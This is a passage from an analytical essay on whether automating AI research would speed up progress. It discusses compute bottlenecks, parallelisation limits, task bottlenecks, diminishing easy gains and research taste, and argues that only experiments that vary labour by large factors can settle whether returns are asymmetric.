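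Davidson argues, in part, that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in economic studies often varies by only a factor of about two, but automated research would change it by factors of thousands. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

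AI researchers can also use less compute in the ways described earlier, such as learning from smaller experiments and stopping failing ones early. These methods have no clear equivalent in a washing-machine factory. At a purely theoretical extreme, an enormous number of AI workers could replace the chips by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson adds that progress might not need compute-heavy experiments at all if another approach works, such as improving the tools around a finished model.

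Davidson also draws on the economist Charles Jones's idea that firms can replace one input with another more easily in the long run. At first, new workers have to share the existing machines, but over the years firms find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. This seems too quick if they need long experiments to find out which new way of working is better, because thinking faster does not shorten the experiments.

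The arguments about factories weaken the evidence for a low σ but are not evidence for a high one. Davidson bases his preferred range largely on his own judgement, after talking to AI researchers, of what abundant labour could do with fixed compute. He acknowledges that a sceptic who finds these savings unimpressive can accept a low ceiling.

Even within Davidson's range, a large cut in labour can slow progress by a much larger factor than an equally large increase speeds it up. At ρ = −0.2, a tenth of the labour slows progress by a factor of 3.6, not much more than the speed-up of 2.8 from ten times the labour. But a thousandth of the labour slows it by a factor of about 96, while a thousand times the labour speeds it up by a factor of only 10. Davidson regards the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 as small in the early stages, but at a thousand times the labour, the speed-up is 10 for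 ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0.

Better algorithms might also ease the compute limit directly. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that capability. Davidson therefore objects to treating experiments as a fixed input. A sceptic can use the near-frontier model to reply, as Whitfill and Wu do, that the same improvement also makes the frontier training run more powerful, so the ratio of research compute to training compute does not change.

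A company could get around a shortage of compute if it paused making its best models more capable and used each improvement to train equally capable models with less compute. It could then run more experiments at that level of capability. But this would delay a more powerful model, and what the company learnt might not apply to the larger models it eventually wanted to train.

Davidson gives two replies to the near-frontier objection. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of the company's compute, in which case x can rise. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over ten years. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not.

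The historical reply is stronger against the idea that near-frontier experiments were the main constraint throughout the decade than against the idea that they have recently become one. Suppose σ is 0.5, and a field starts with a tenth of its present labour and twice its present number of near-frontier experiments. By the present, its research effort has grown about fivefold despite the loss of half its experiments, because labour was so scarce at the start. Another tenfold increase in labour alone would less than double research effort.

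### The dispute about initial conditions

Greenblatt's reply to Davidson starts with the choice of equal weights. He imagines a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as good as a median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob applied the manufacturing estimate with equal weights, he would conclude that billions of superhuman researchers could make progress only a few times faster than he does. Real companies already make progress far faster than that. Bob's mistake would be to assume that labour and compute were equally scarce in his world.

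The same mistake is possible with compute. If a company had today's researchers but only one man with an abacus for compute, its staff could use the same formula to argue that modern chips would barely help them. Greenblatt argues that we can't interpret a ceiling measured relative to the present until someone has shown where the present lies on the curve.

He thinks history makes it hard to argue that compute and labour are near balance today. By his estimate, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while parallel labour on frontier research grew by only three or four. The ratio of compute to labour therefore rose at least ten-thousandfold. If ρ is −0.4 and the inputs are balanced now, compute must have been so scarce at the start of that period that having ten times as many researchers would have sped up progress by only about 4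 per cent. If the inputs were balanced at the start, labour must be so scarce now that having ten times as many researchers would make progress about nine times as fast.

Both stories are a problem for someone who expects little from extra labour today. The first implies that researchers were almost useless in a period when they seem to have made important advances, and the second implies a large speed-up. Someone defending that view could say that better tools have made each researcher more productive, so effective labour has grown much more than the number of people, but tools would have to account for most of a ten-thousandfold gap.

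In the discussion that followed, Davidson found this convincing against a simple CES function with raw compute, but less so against the near-frontier version. He guessed that E had stayed about level or shrunk a little over the decade, while effective labour had grown perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. The ratio of labour to E would then have risen by a factor of about ten. With ρ = −0.4 and the two inputs in balance today, the elasticity for labour would have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.5, so experiments would have become more of a constraint, but extra labour would still have been useful.

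Davidson also defended equal weights as a rough description of the present. Companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs seem valuable. He argued that people in a world short of labour, like Bob's, would be able to tell, because a company there would pay almost nothing for more chips when Bob could not use the ones he had.

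This is good evidence that neither input has become worthless. But it doesn't show how quickly the value of labour would fall if there were much more of it, which σ determines. And a company short of labour might still want chips, as SlowCorp would. Davidson conceded a similar point about a company of slow aliens, and called that case probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version.

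Greenblatt tried to build a better model for the sceptic. In it, compute can be a bottleneck over a wide range of conditions in which labour cannot. More compute always speeds up progress, while labour multiplies the rate of progress by a factor that eventually stops rising, at a point that hardly depends on the amount of compute. This could happen if a company with more chips ran larger experiments with the same staff, if many small experiments were always worse than a few large ones, and if nobody could improve the design of an experiment beyond a certain point.

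Under CES with σ = 0.5, if a company gets ten times as many chips, its researchers become scarce again, and ten times the labour brings a speed-up of 5.5 instead of 1.8. In Greenblatt's alternative, the speed-up would stay at 1.8 however many chips the company bought. Under his model, if labour and compute kept growing in step, extra labour would eventually achieve nothing. Greenblatt found that prediction rather wild. Davidson thought it less wild because the smallest experiments might become useless as models grew, but he doubted that the limit would appear before progress was ten times faster.

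The one-sided model fits the long growth of compute better than a low-σ CES function does, so it is probably the sceptic's best option. But it still requires extra labour to stop helping close to the number and ability of today's researchers. Greenblatt remained sceptical of the model for this reason, and neither he nor Davidson offered a measurement of where extra labour stops helping.

### When small experiments mislead

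The strongest argument for a compute limit is that researchers cannot learn what they need from small models. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low. More generally, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over five years, these rates would compound to about 8 times for small models and 98 times for frontier models.

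A team that worked only at small scale could therefore miss the most valuable ideas and collect many that help small models but fail on large ones. Adding a thousand researchers would produce more candidate ideas without showing which ones work at large scale. Every serious candidate would still need a test near frontier scale, so labour and near-frontier experiments would be strong complements.

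Researchers can test an idea at several small sizes instead of relying on one. If it saves 2 per cent of compute in a tiny model, then 4 and 6 per cent in models each ten times larger than the last, the trend is more informative than any single result. Chan and colleagues point out that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, and suggest that more research could improve it. The GPT-4 predictions mentioned earlier are an example of it working. However, predicting how one chosen method will scale is easier than choosing between two methods with nearly identical trends, or foreseeing that a trend will break.

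Tests on small models may also fail to detect improvements in some capabilities. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A small model that gets each step right 50 per cent of the time solves about one problem in a million. If a better training method raises its accuracy per step to 60 per cent, it solves about one in 27,000. Both versions would almost certainly score zero on a test of a few hundred problems. If the same method raised another model's accuracy per step from 90 to 95 per cent, that model's score would rise from 12 to 36 per cent.

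In this example, researchers could see the gain in the small model by marking individual steps instead of final answers, or by using shorter problems. These methods work when a hard task breaks down into parts that a small model can sometimes do. They help less if the ability depends on something only large models learn, or if nobody knows which parts to measure.

The difficulty is greater for training methods in which a model makes its own attempts and learns from those that succeed, as Chan and colleagues describe for recent progress in mathematics and coding. A small model that never succeeds on hard problems has nothing to learn from, so researchers can't use it to compare two such methods on those problems. They can give it easier problems, or try the methods on a large model the company has already trained. Using the large model avoids training a new one from scratch, but it still takes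 much more compute than a small experiment, and researchers can't test changes to the model's basic design this way.

No one has settled how often these problems arise. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work. Ho and Whitfill propose testing directly how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they usually carry over, compute may limit labour less than the near-frontier model implies. But a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

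## What other mechanisms limit what extra labour achieves?

Extra labour might achieve little even at a company with plenty of chips. Its researchers could get in each other's way, or spend their time waiting for one slow step. They could also run out of easy improvements, or already be choosing experiments about as well as anyone could. These mechanisms differ in how they would make progress change as labour is added or removed, and several limit only one kind of labour.

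### Working in parallel

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the usual formula for the parallelisation penalty to compare adding researchers with speeding them up. It raises the number of researchers to the power 0.6, then raises total labour to the power 0.5 because compute stays fixed. Thirty times as many researchers would make software progress 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times faster. If the original researchers thought thirty times faster instead, the parallelisation penalty wouldn't apply, because they would have no extra colleagues to coordinate with, and progress would be 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times faster. Both changes together would make progress about 15 times faster.

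Both curves are power laws and therefore symmetric, so a parallelisation penalty makes returns asymmetric only if it gets worse as a company grows. The exponents are also rough estimates. After comparing this result with surveys and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden settled on a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

The penalty probably gets worse once the workforce is large enough. In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large workforces. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably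 over several rounds.

Trammell concludes that the ability to use many researchers at once is a technology, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes whatever helps a company divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel.

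Suppose a company can use at most 5,000 researchers at once, and progress is proportional to their number up to that limit. If it already employs 5,000, ten times as many would add nothing, but a tenth as many would make progress ten times slower. If it employs 500, multiplying or dividing that number by ten would do the same to progress. Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter constraint, which suggests that human workforces have mostly been below the limit, but a fast-growing AI workforce could exceed it.

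The limit can also rise. Trammell expects a large one-time increase when AI researchers replace people, because the AIs can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. After that, the outcome depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, it never limits progress. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep raising it indefinitely.

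Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring what each group achieves in a fixed period. If groups a thousand times larger made progress in line with the usual formula, it would be hard to argue that there is a nearby limit on what extra labour can achieve.

### Waiting in sequence

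Some delays remain no matter how well people coordinate. Trammell points out that training runs and experiments include computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment.

Suppose a line of research needs 20 experiments in a row, each with a week of thinking and a week of running. If the researchers think ten times faster and nothing else changes, the work goes 1.8 times faster. If they think ten times slower, it takes 5.5 times as long. This is the same flattening curve as in the previous section, but here more chips would not remove the bottleneck.

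Better researchers might need 10 experiments instead of 20, which would halve the time even if they thought no faster. Researchers can also start several possible next experiments before the last result arrives, though this wastes some compute. If a faster team regularly finished lines of research in much less time than the experiments alone used to take, waiting for results would limit progress less than this example suggests.

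### Tasks that stay slow

A similar limit appears when extra labour speeds up most tasks but not all. Suppose a project consists of ten one-day tasks. If AI makes nine of them ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if those nine tasks took no time, the project would still take a day, so the speed-up could never exceed 10 times. If the same nine tasks became ten times slower, the project would take 91 days, or 9.1 times as long.

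Computer scientists know this ceiling as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it almost instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1−f). *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses this rule in a forecast. METR guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would give a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times over human labour alone. If f were 0.99, the speed-up would be 100 times.

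The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more general model of tasks that applies to any field of research. The effect of AI depends on three things: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks between tasks. If r(j) is the output of task j, total research output is

R = [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

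The exponent θ sets how easily one task can substitute for another, as ρ does for labour and compute in the CES formula. The more negative θ is, the more the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones also lets a laboratory move money between tasks, which the ten-task example does not allow.

Suppose θ is −1 and machines account for a third of the research budget. If those machines became infinitely productive, their tasks would take no time, so the research would take two-thirds as long, making it 1.5 times faster. The laboratory could also spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining work, making it 1.5 times faster again. The total speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI performed only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators did the rest, the speed-up would be at most 1.44.

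Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference. In Jones's example, infinitely productive AI could speed progress up at most fourfold if it took over a quarter of current human research tasks, and at most 225-fold if it took over 90 per cent. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of human tasks, however good it is at them. Jones expects far higher ceilings in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in fields such as drug development, which depend on physical experiments.

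These ceilings depend heavily on how well tasks can replace each other, so knowing what share of tasks still needs people is not enough to estimate how far progress could speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most research that a fixed group of people could achieve with unlimited AI labour. When AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the ceiling is 10 times what people could do alone if tasks cannot replace each other at all. It rises to 100 times if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and to about 370 times at 0.61, the value used in the paper's calibration.

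A slow task also limits only labour that cannot help with it. If people who could do every task worked ten times faster, the project of ten tasks would take a tenth of the time, and if they worked ten times slower, it would take ten times as long. Returns to labour can therefore be symmetric even when returns to AI labour are poor. Losing researchers usually slows every task, while adding AI systems may speed up only some, so comparing the two can make returns look asymmetric because the kinds of labour differ. AutomatedCorp avoids this problem because its AI researchers can do the whole job.

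Jones's model also predicts that if machines become more productive at a fixed set of tasks, a laboratory will spend a growing share of its budget on the tasks that still need people. In the example with θ = −1, making machines 100 times more productive would cut their share of the budget from a third to about 5 per cent. If their share stayed the same or rose even though they had taken over no new tasks, the bottlenecks would be weaker than Jones assumes. A company's total spending on AI would not be enough to test this, because in practice AI keeps taking over new tasks, which raises its share.

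### Easy gains running out

Extra labour may also achieve less because earlier labour of the same kind has already found everything it can reach. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheap and quick but can reach only the lower part of the tree, while a person works more slowly but can reach every apple.

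If the robot can reach a fraction h of the apples, the fraction left on the tree is

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI labour, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Human labour reduces both terms, while AI labour reduces only the first.

Suppose there are 100 apples and the robot can reach 40. Each run of the robot picks half of the apples still within its reach, and a person picks a tenth of all the remaining apples each week. The robot's first run picks 20 apples, which would take the person about two weeks. Its second picks 10 and its third picks 5. The person could match two runs in less than three and a half weeks, and any number of runs in at most about five.

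This can produce strong asymmetry. Ten runs in the same period pick almost 40 apples, twice as many as one run. A tenth of a run picks only 2.7, about 7.5 times fewer than one run. The size of the asymmetry depends on the period, because at the start ten robots would pick apples ten times as fast as one.

People in this model have no such ceiling, since each week of human work removes the same proportion of what remains. After the robot has finished, they carry on at the same proportional rate from a better starting point. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect a new AI system to cause a one-time jump in progress, not a permanent acceleration. They expect another jump when a stronger system with a higher ceiling arrives. They add that real progress would look smoother, because companies release new systems often and AI also helps people with their own work.

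Some evidence from early 2026 fits this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Karpathy described them as real improvements but not yet groundbreaking research. Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of the value of agents on such problems as of March 2026, roughly a week of professional work and roughly a month, and call their reading of the evidence very loose.

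They also compare human and AI contributions to a public competition to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible. Competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced it by 21 per cent, while two AI contributions each saved only about 1 per cent. However, Muon appeared in October 2024, when training still took half an hour, and the AI contributions came much later, after people had found most of the large savings. A fairer comparison would start people and agents from the same version of the program.

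If the same agent could return to the same problem and gain as much as it did the first time, without new human discoveries or a stronger underlying system, that would be evidence against the model. Trammell's proposed experiment could not show this by itself, because a large group of agents might achieve little extra either through poor coordination or because the easy gains had run out. Comparing ten agents working for a week with one agent working for ten weeks could help distinguish these explanations. The single agent should achieve more if coordination is the problem, whereas both should stop at about the same point if easy gains are running out.

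### Ceilings on individual algorithms

An AI system depends on many algorithms, and some have less room to improve than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent efficiency, no amount of labour can make it more than twice as efficient.

Even an algorithm without a low ceiling can stop mattering if another one does not improve. Suppose training requires two processes whose compute costs add up, so overall efficiency A follows

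1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both processes cost the same at first and researchers make the second one ten times more efficient, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.8. Further work on the second process can never reduce the original total by more than a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be especially helpful with improvements that take few resources to check, such as running finished models more efficiently, and less helpful with a model's basic design. This could cause a burst of progress that stalls when the harder parts become the bottleneck.

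These ceilings limit how much researchers can improve an algorithm, and more labour only gets them to the limit sooner. Once an algorithm reaches its ceiling, a company can move its researchers to other parts of the system, so a few exhausted algorithms need not make labour much less useful. A new design might also avoid the ceiling. For example, researchers who can't make an efficient kernel any faster might invent a model that needs fewer calculations. Large and repeated savings like this would show that the ceilings on existing algorithms are a poor guide to how far the whole field can progress.

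Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first fully automate AI research, software efficiency will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its overall ceiling, though they say this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In their model, r, which determines whether progress accelerates, declines steadily as software approaches the ceiling. With their median values, progress starts to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. If they are even roughly right, a ceiling on all of software cannot explain why extra labour would achieve little today.

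### Choosing experiments

Labour also affects which experiments a company runs. If better research taste doubles the share of experiments that lead to a useful improvement, progress is twice as fast with the same chips.

This kind of labour is hard to replace with a larger number of less skilled researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that formulas that treat labour as a single quantity imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper finds this implausible.

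The AI Futures Model gives research taste a separate place. The overview of the model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), distinguishes it from coding, which helps a company carry out experiments faster. The calculation has roughly these steps:

1. People and AI systems share the coding tasks, and AI can do more of them as it improves. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an exponent of −2 in the CES formula.
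2. The model raises total coding labour to a power of about 0.5, to allow for the parallelisation penalty.
3. A second CES formula combines this labour with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, a measure of how much experimental work the company gets done. Its exponent is about −0.15, so labour and compute are only slight complements.
4. The model multiplies throughput by research taste to give research effort.
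5. Research effort improves algorithms, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better algorithms lead to AI systems that can do more coding and have better taste.

If labour and compute have equal weights in the third step, ten times the coding labour would make progress about 1.7 times faster, and a tenth of the labour would make it about 1.8 times slower. The speed-up eventually levels off, but only at almost 90 times. These results depend heavily on the weights. The developers' 90 per cent range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201 times, which covers everything from a severe bottleneck to hardly any.

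Better taste speeds up progress in direct proportion, because it multiplies everything the company's experiments achieve. The model gives the top 0.1 per cent of researchers at least 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. A survey of twelve people gave some support for this within the human range, but the model also applies it to AI systems far beyond that range. At nine standard deviations above the median, taste would be about 45 times the median, and there are no researchers at that level to check the figure against.

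In the fastest scenarios, taste improves so quickly that each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the one before, even without better coding or more chips. This happens if better AI systems gain taste faster than new ideas become harder to find. Better coding matters less and less in these scenarios because experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

The developers say data support only some of the model's parameters and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR counted 33 parameters and found that changing one of them, which describes how quickly AI systems become able to handle longer tasks, could move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters and leaves out taste, but still predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032.

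That agreement is weak evidence about returns to labour. METR found that the weight on labour had only a modest effect on the predicted date, because both compute and AI labour grow quickly in the model. People could therefore agree on the date and still disagree widely about what ten times the labour would achieve at fixed compute.

### The saturation claim

Better labour might hardly help if present researchers already choose their experiments nearly as well as possible. Suppose their choices achieve 90 per cent of what the best possible choices would achieve with the same compute. Choosing perfectly would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.1. If choosing at random achieved 10 per cent, switching to random choices would slow progress by a factor of 9. Few other mechanisms would make the gain from better labour so much smaller than the loss from worse labour.

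The best possible choices here are the best anyone could make before seeing the results. A high failure rate is therefore not enough to refute the claim, since even an ideal researcher might need 20 attempts to find a good idea. Differences between researchers are more informative. If the best researchers really have several times the taste of the median one, the median researcher cannot be close to the limit. But a company may already let its best people make the most important choices, so a defender of the claim could say that only those people are close to the limit.

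This version requires human ability to reach its maximum exactly where more ability would stop helping. That is possible, but the lack of better researchers to compare with is no evidence for it, as the example of the slow aliens illustrates.

Muon is weak evidence against complete saturation. It came from work on a small model, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. With better choices, someone might have found it earlier using the same compute. But it is a single success, and the many similar ideas that failed are easy to forget. Giving different researchers the same compute and the same set of possible experiments would provide stronger evidence. If some of them consistently achieved far more than a company's usual decision-makers, the saturation claim would be wrong.

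### What each mechanism predicts

The table uses the worked examples above, so its numbers illustrate the shape of each curve and are not estimates for a real company. "Better labour" means workers who are faster or more skilled, with headcount unchanged.

| Mechanism | Ten times the labour | A tenth of the labour | Better labour, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant parallelisation penalty, more workers | 2.0 times faster | 2.0 times slower | 3.2 times faster if each works ten times faster |
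| Company already at its limit for parallel work | No faster | 10 times slower | Faster if each worker can achieve more alone |
| Experiments take half the time, labour changes in speed | 1.8 times faster | 5.5 times slower | Faster still if skill reduces the number of experiments |
| One task in ten does not change | 5.3 times faster | 9.1 times slower | No ceiling if labour also improves at that task |
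| Easy gains run out for AI agents | 2.0 times the gain in the same period | 7.5 times less gain | New gains come within reach |
| Algorithm at 50 per cent efficiency | Reaches its ceiling sooner | Reaches its ceiling later | Same ceiling, unless a new method avoids it |
| AI Futures Model with equal weights, coding labour only | 1.7 times faster | 1.8 times slower | 3.7 times faster if taste rises from the median to the top 0.1 per cent |
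| Saturated choice of experiments, labour affects only choices | At most 1.1 times faster | Up to 9 times slower if choices become random | At most 1.1 times faster |

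## Why does a claim of asymmetry need labour to be varied, and by how much?

Almost any of the mechanisms in the previous section could be at work in an AI company today without its staff knowing which. The mechanisms differ mainly in what would happen with far more or far less labour, and the staff only ever see what happens with the labour they have. The case for changing the amount of labour on purpose has four steps:

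1. Asymmetry is a comparison of two ratios, the gain G(k) and the loss D(k). Each ratio compares progress at the present amount of labour with progress at some other amount.
2. Someone who studies a company at one moment sees progress at the present amount only.
3. Many different curves pass through that one point, and they give different values of G(k) and D(k).
4. Studying the present amount more closely therefore cannot show whether returns are asymmetric, unless other knowledge rules out most of the curves.

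The three invented curves from the first section illustrate the third step. They have the same present rate of progress and the same present elasticity, so measuring both exactly would not show which curve is right, or whether ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times faster or 5.5 times faster.

The argument counts equally against inferring symmetry. A power law and the estimate that SlowCorp would be ten times slower than NormalCorp are also claims about amounts of labour that nobody has observed. The slow aliens example is a reason to start from a roughly symmetrical guess, but a measurement should replace that guess, as Greenblatt and Lifland accept.

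### Predictions far from the data

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask what would happen under conditions very unlike those on record. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), give the example of a model that relates a US president's approval rating to inflation. The model may give a good estimate for a rise in inflation of 2 percentage points. The same calculation will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, although nothing in the American data resembles that case.

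The usual margins of error give little protection because, although they widen far from the data, they still assume that the model has the right shape. King and Zeng show an example in which a straight line and a gentle curve fit the same observations about equally well, but further from the data the curve falls outside the straight line's margin of error.

They also prove a general limit on how far two such models can diverge. Suppose two models g₁ and g₂ agree at a point X* in the middle of the data, and their slopes never exceed M₁ and M₂. Then at any other point x,

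|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (M₁ + M₂) × |x − X*|.

Each model's prediction can differ from the shared value at X* by at most the model's greatest slope times the distance from X*, so the maximum disagreement between two models grows in proportion to that distance. Two particular models may still stay close together, but checking them only near X* gives no evidence that they do.

Similar reasoning applies to research labour on logarithmic axes. Suppose extra labour never slows progress and never speeds it up more than proportionally, so elasticity always lies between 0 and 1. Two curves that agree today can then differ by a factor of up to 2 at twice the labour and 10 at ten times the labour. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, each 50 times faster, so the curves could differ there by a factor of up to 2,500.

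Ho and Whitfill have the same worry about Charles Jones's formula from the first section. It was meant for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automated AI research might multiply its inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years.

King and Zeng see no point in searching for a better model of the same data, because there are no observations far outside the range of that data to show that the model is better. Better data, better theory or a different question can help. For AI research, a different question might be what one per cent more labour would do. A company could answer that without going far from its present size, but the answer would not settle the question of asymmetry.

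A researcher who already knew the shape of the curve would not need to worry about how far a counterfactual lies from the data. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics of King and Zeng's method, treats such certainty as unusual and recommends checking against the data in all other cases. Nobody can claim that certainty about AI research, so only better theory might remove the need for an experiment.

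### When a mechanism can stand in for an experiment

Engineers can often predict what will happen under conditions they have never tried because they know relationships that hold over a wide range of conditions. The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a relationship invariant if it would continue to hold when an intervention changes the quantities in it. For example, the pressure of a gas in a rigid container rises with its temperature in a known way, so an engineer can work out the new pressure before heating the container.

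He gives the barometer and the weather as an example of a relationship without this property. A low reading usually comes before a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one, because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

A good test of labour would need an intervention as Woodward defines it. The intervention must change the amount of labour, affect progress only through labour, and have no connection with the other causes of progress. Ordinary hiring often breaks the last condition, because a company that has raised money tends to hire people and buy chips at the same time. An event that no researcher planned can meet all three conditions, which makes it a natural experiment.

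Invariance is a matter of degree. The ideal gas law, for example, holds well at ordinary pressures but fails at very high ones, so an engineer needs to know both the law and where it stops holding. A mechanistic model of AI research could replace an experiment on labour if people had tested its parts separately and had reason to think each part stays the same as labour changes.

In the previous section's example, researchers do 20 experiments in sequence, alternating a week of thinking with a week of running. A company can time its experiments, and chips don't run faster when researchers think faster, so the running time is invariant. But the estimate that researchers who think ten times faster would finish 1.8 times sooner also assumes that they would still need 20 experiments. If the extra thought let them manage with 10, the work would take 11 weeks instead of 40, which is 3.6 times faster.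 However precisely a company times its experiments, it cannot learn from this whether faster researchers would still need 20.

The idea that compute is a bottleneck has the same weakness. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments of a given size, but researchers might learn more from small experiments if they had ten times as long to design and study them. The saturation claim is weaker still, because no one has measured what the best possible choices of experiment would achieve.

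A known physical limit is another substitute for an experiment, because it rules out every curve that goes above it. For example, a kernel at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed, however many engineers work on it. But this limits algorithmic progress as a whole only if researchers could not find a way around the kernel, which is again a claim about what more labour could do.

Woodward thinks intervening is a particularly effective way to establish a cause, but not the only one. Philosophers disagree about how much a mechanism adds to the evidence for a causal claim. Russo and Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing such a claim takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that accounts for this difference. They had medicine in mind, but *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022) takes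 up the dispute over whether the thesis also applies to social research.

Critics find the requirement too strong or too vague. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, points out that it doesn't specify which mechanism researchers need evidence of, or how much. She supports two weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones. Other critics think that either kind of evidence can be enough.

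The usual case for asymmetry falls short even on the most lenient view. It has a plausible mechanism, but the evidence that labour makes a difference comes from companies near their present size. People who expect symmetry can point to a smooth curve, but they cannot explain why the steps of research would keep it smooth.

An experiment alone would also be incomplete, because it wouldn't explain its result. Suppose a company gave a team ten times as many people and progress barely sped up. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody could tell whether the team had too few chips or its members got in each other's way. If they got in each other's way, a smaller number of much faster AI researchers might still speed progress up a great deal.

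### How large the change has to be

Doubling labour barely separates the possibilities, though it is a natural change to try because companies often double in size. The next table uses the CES formula with equal weights and equal starting amounts of labour and compute, and holds compute fixed.

| σ | Half the labour | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 times slower | 1.33 times faster | 1.8 times faster |
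| 1 | 1.41 times slower | 1.41 times faster | 3.2 times faster |
| 2 | 1.37 times slower | 1.46 times faster | 4.3 times faster |

Doubling labour makes progress 33, 41 or 46 per cent faster, depending on the curve. These figures are close because all three curves start with the same slope, and a doubling is too small for them to diverge much. With ten times the labour, the fastest rate of progress is more than twice the slowest.

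An experiment needs far fewer teams if it increases labour tenfold than if it doubles it. Suppose teams with identical resources typically differ in progress by a factor of about 1.65, because some are luckier or better than others. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a true speed-up of 1.33 from one of 1.41, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a company would need about 1,130 teams with normal labour and as many with double. To tell 1.8 from 3.2 after a tenfold increase, it would need about 13 teams with normal labour and 13 with ten times as much.

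An experiment on doubling labour would need more than two thousand whole teams. For comparison, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about studies that measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

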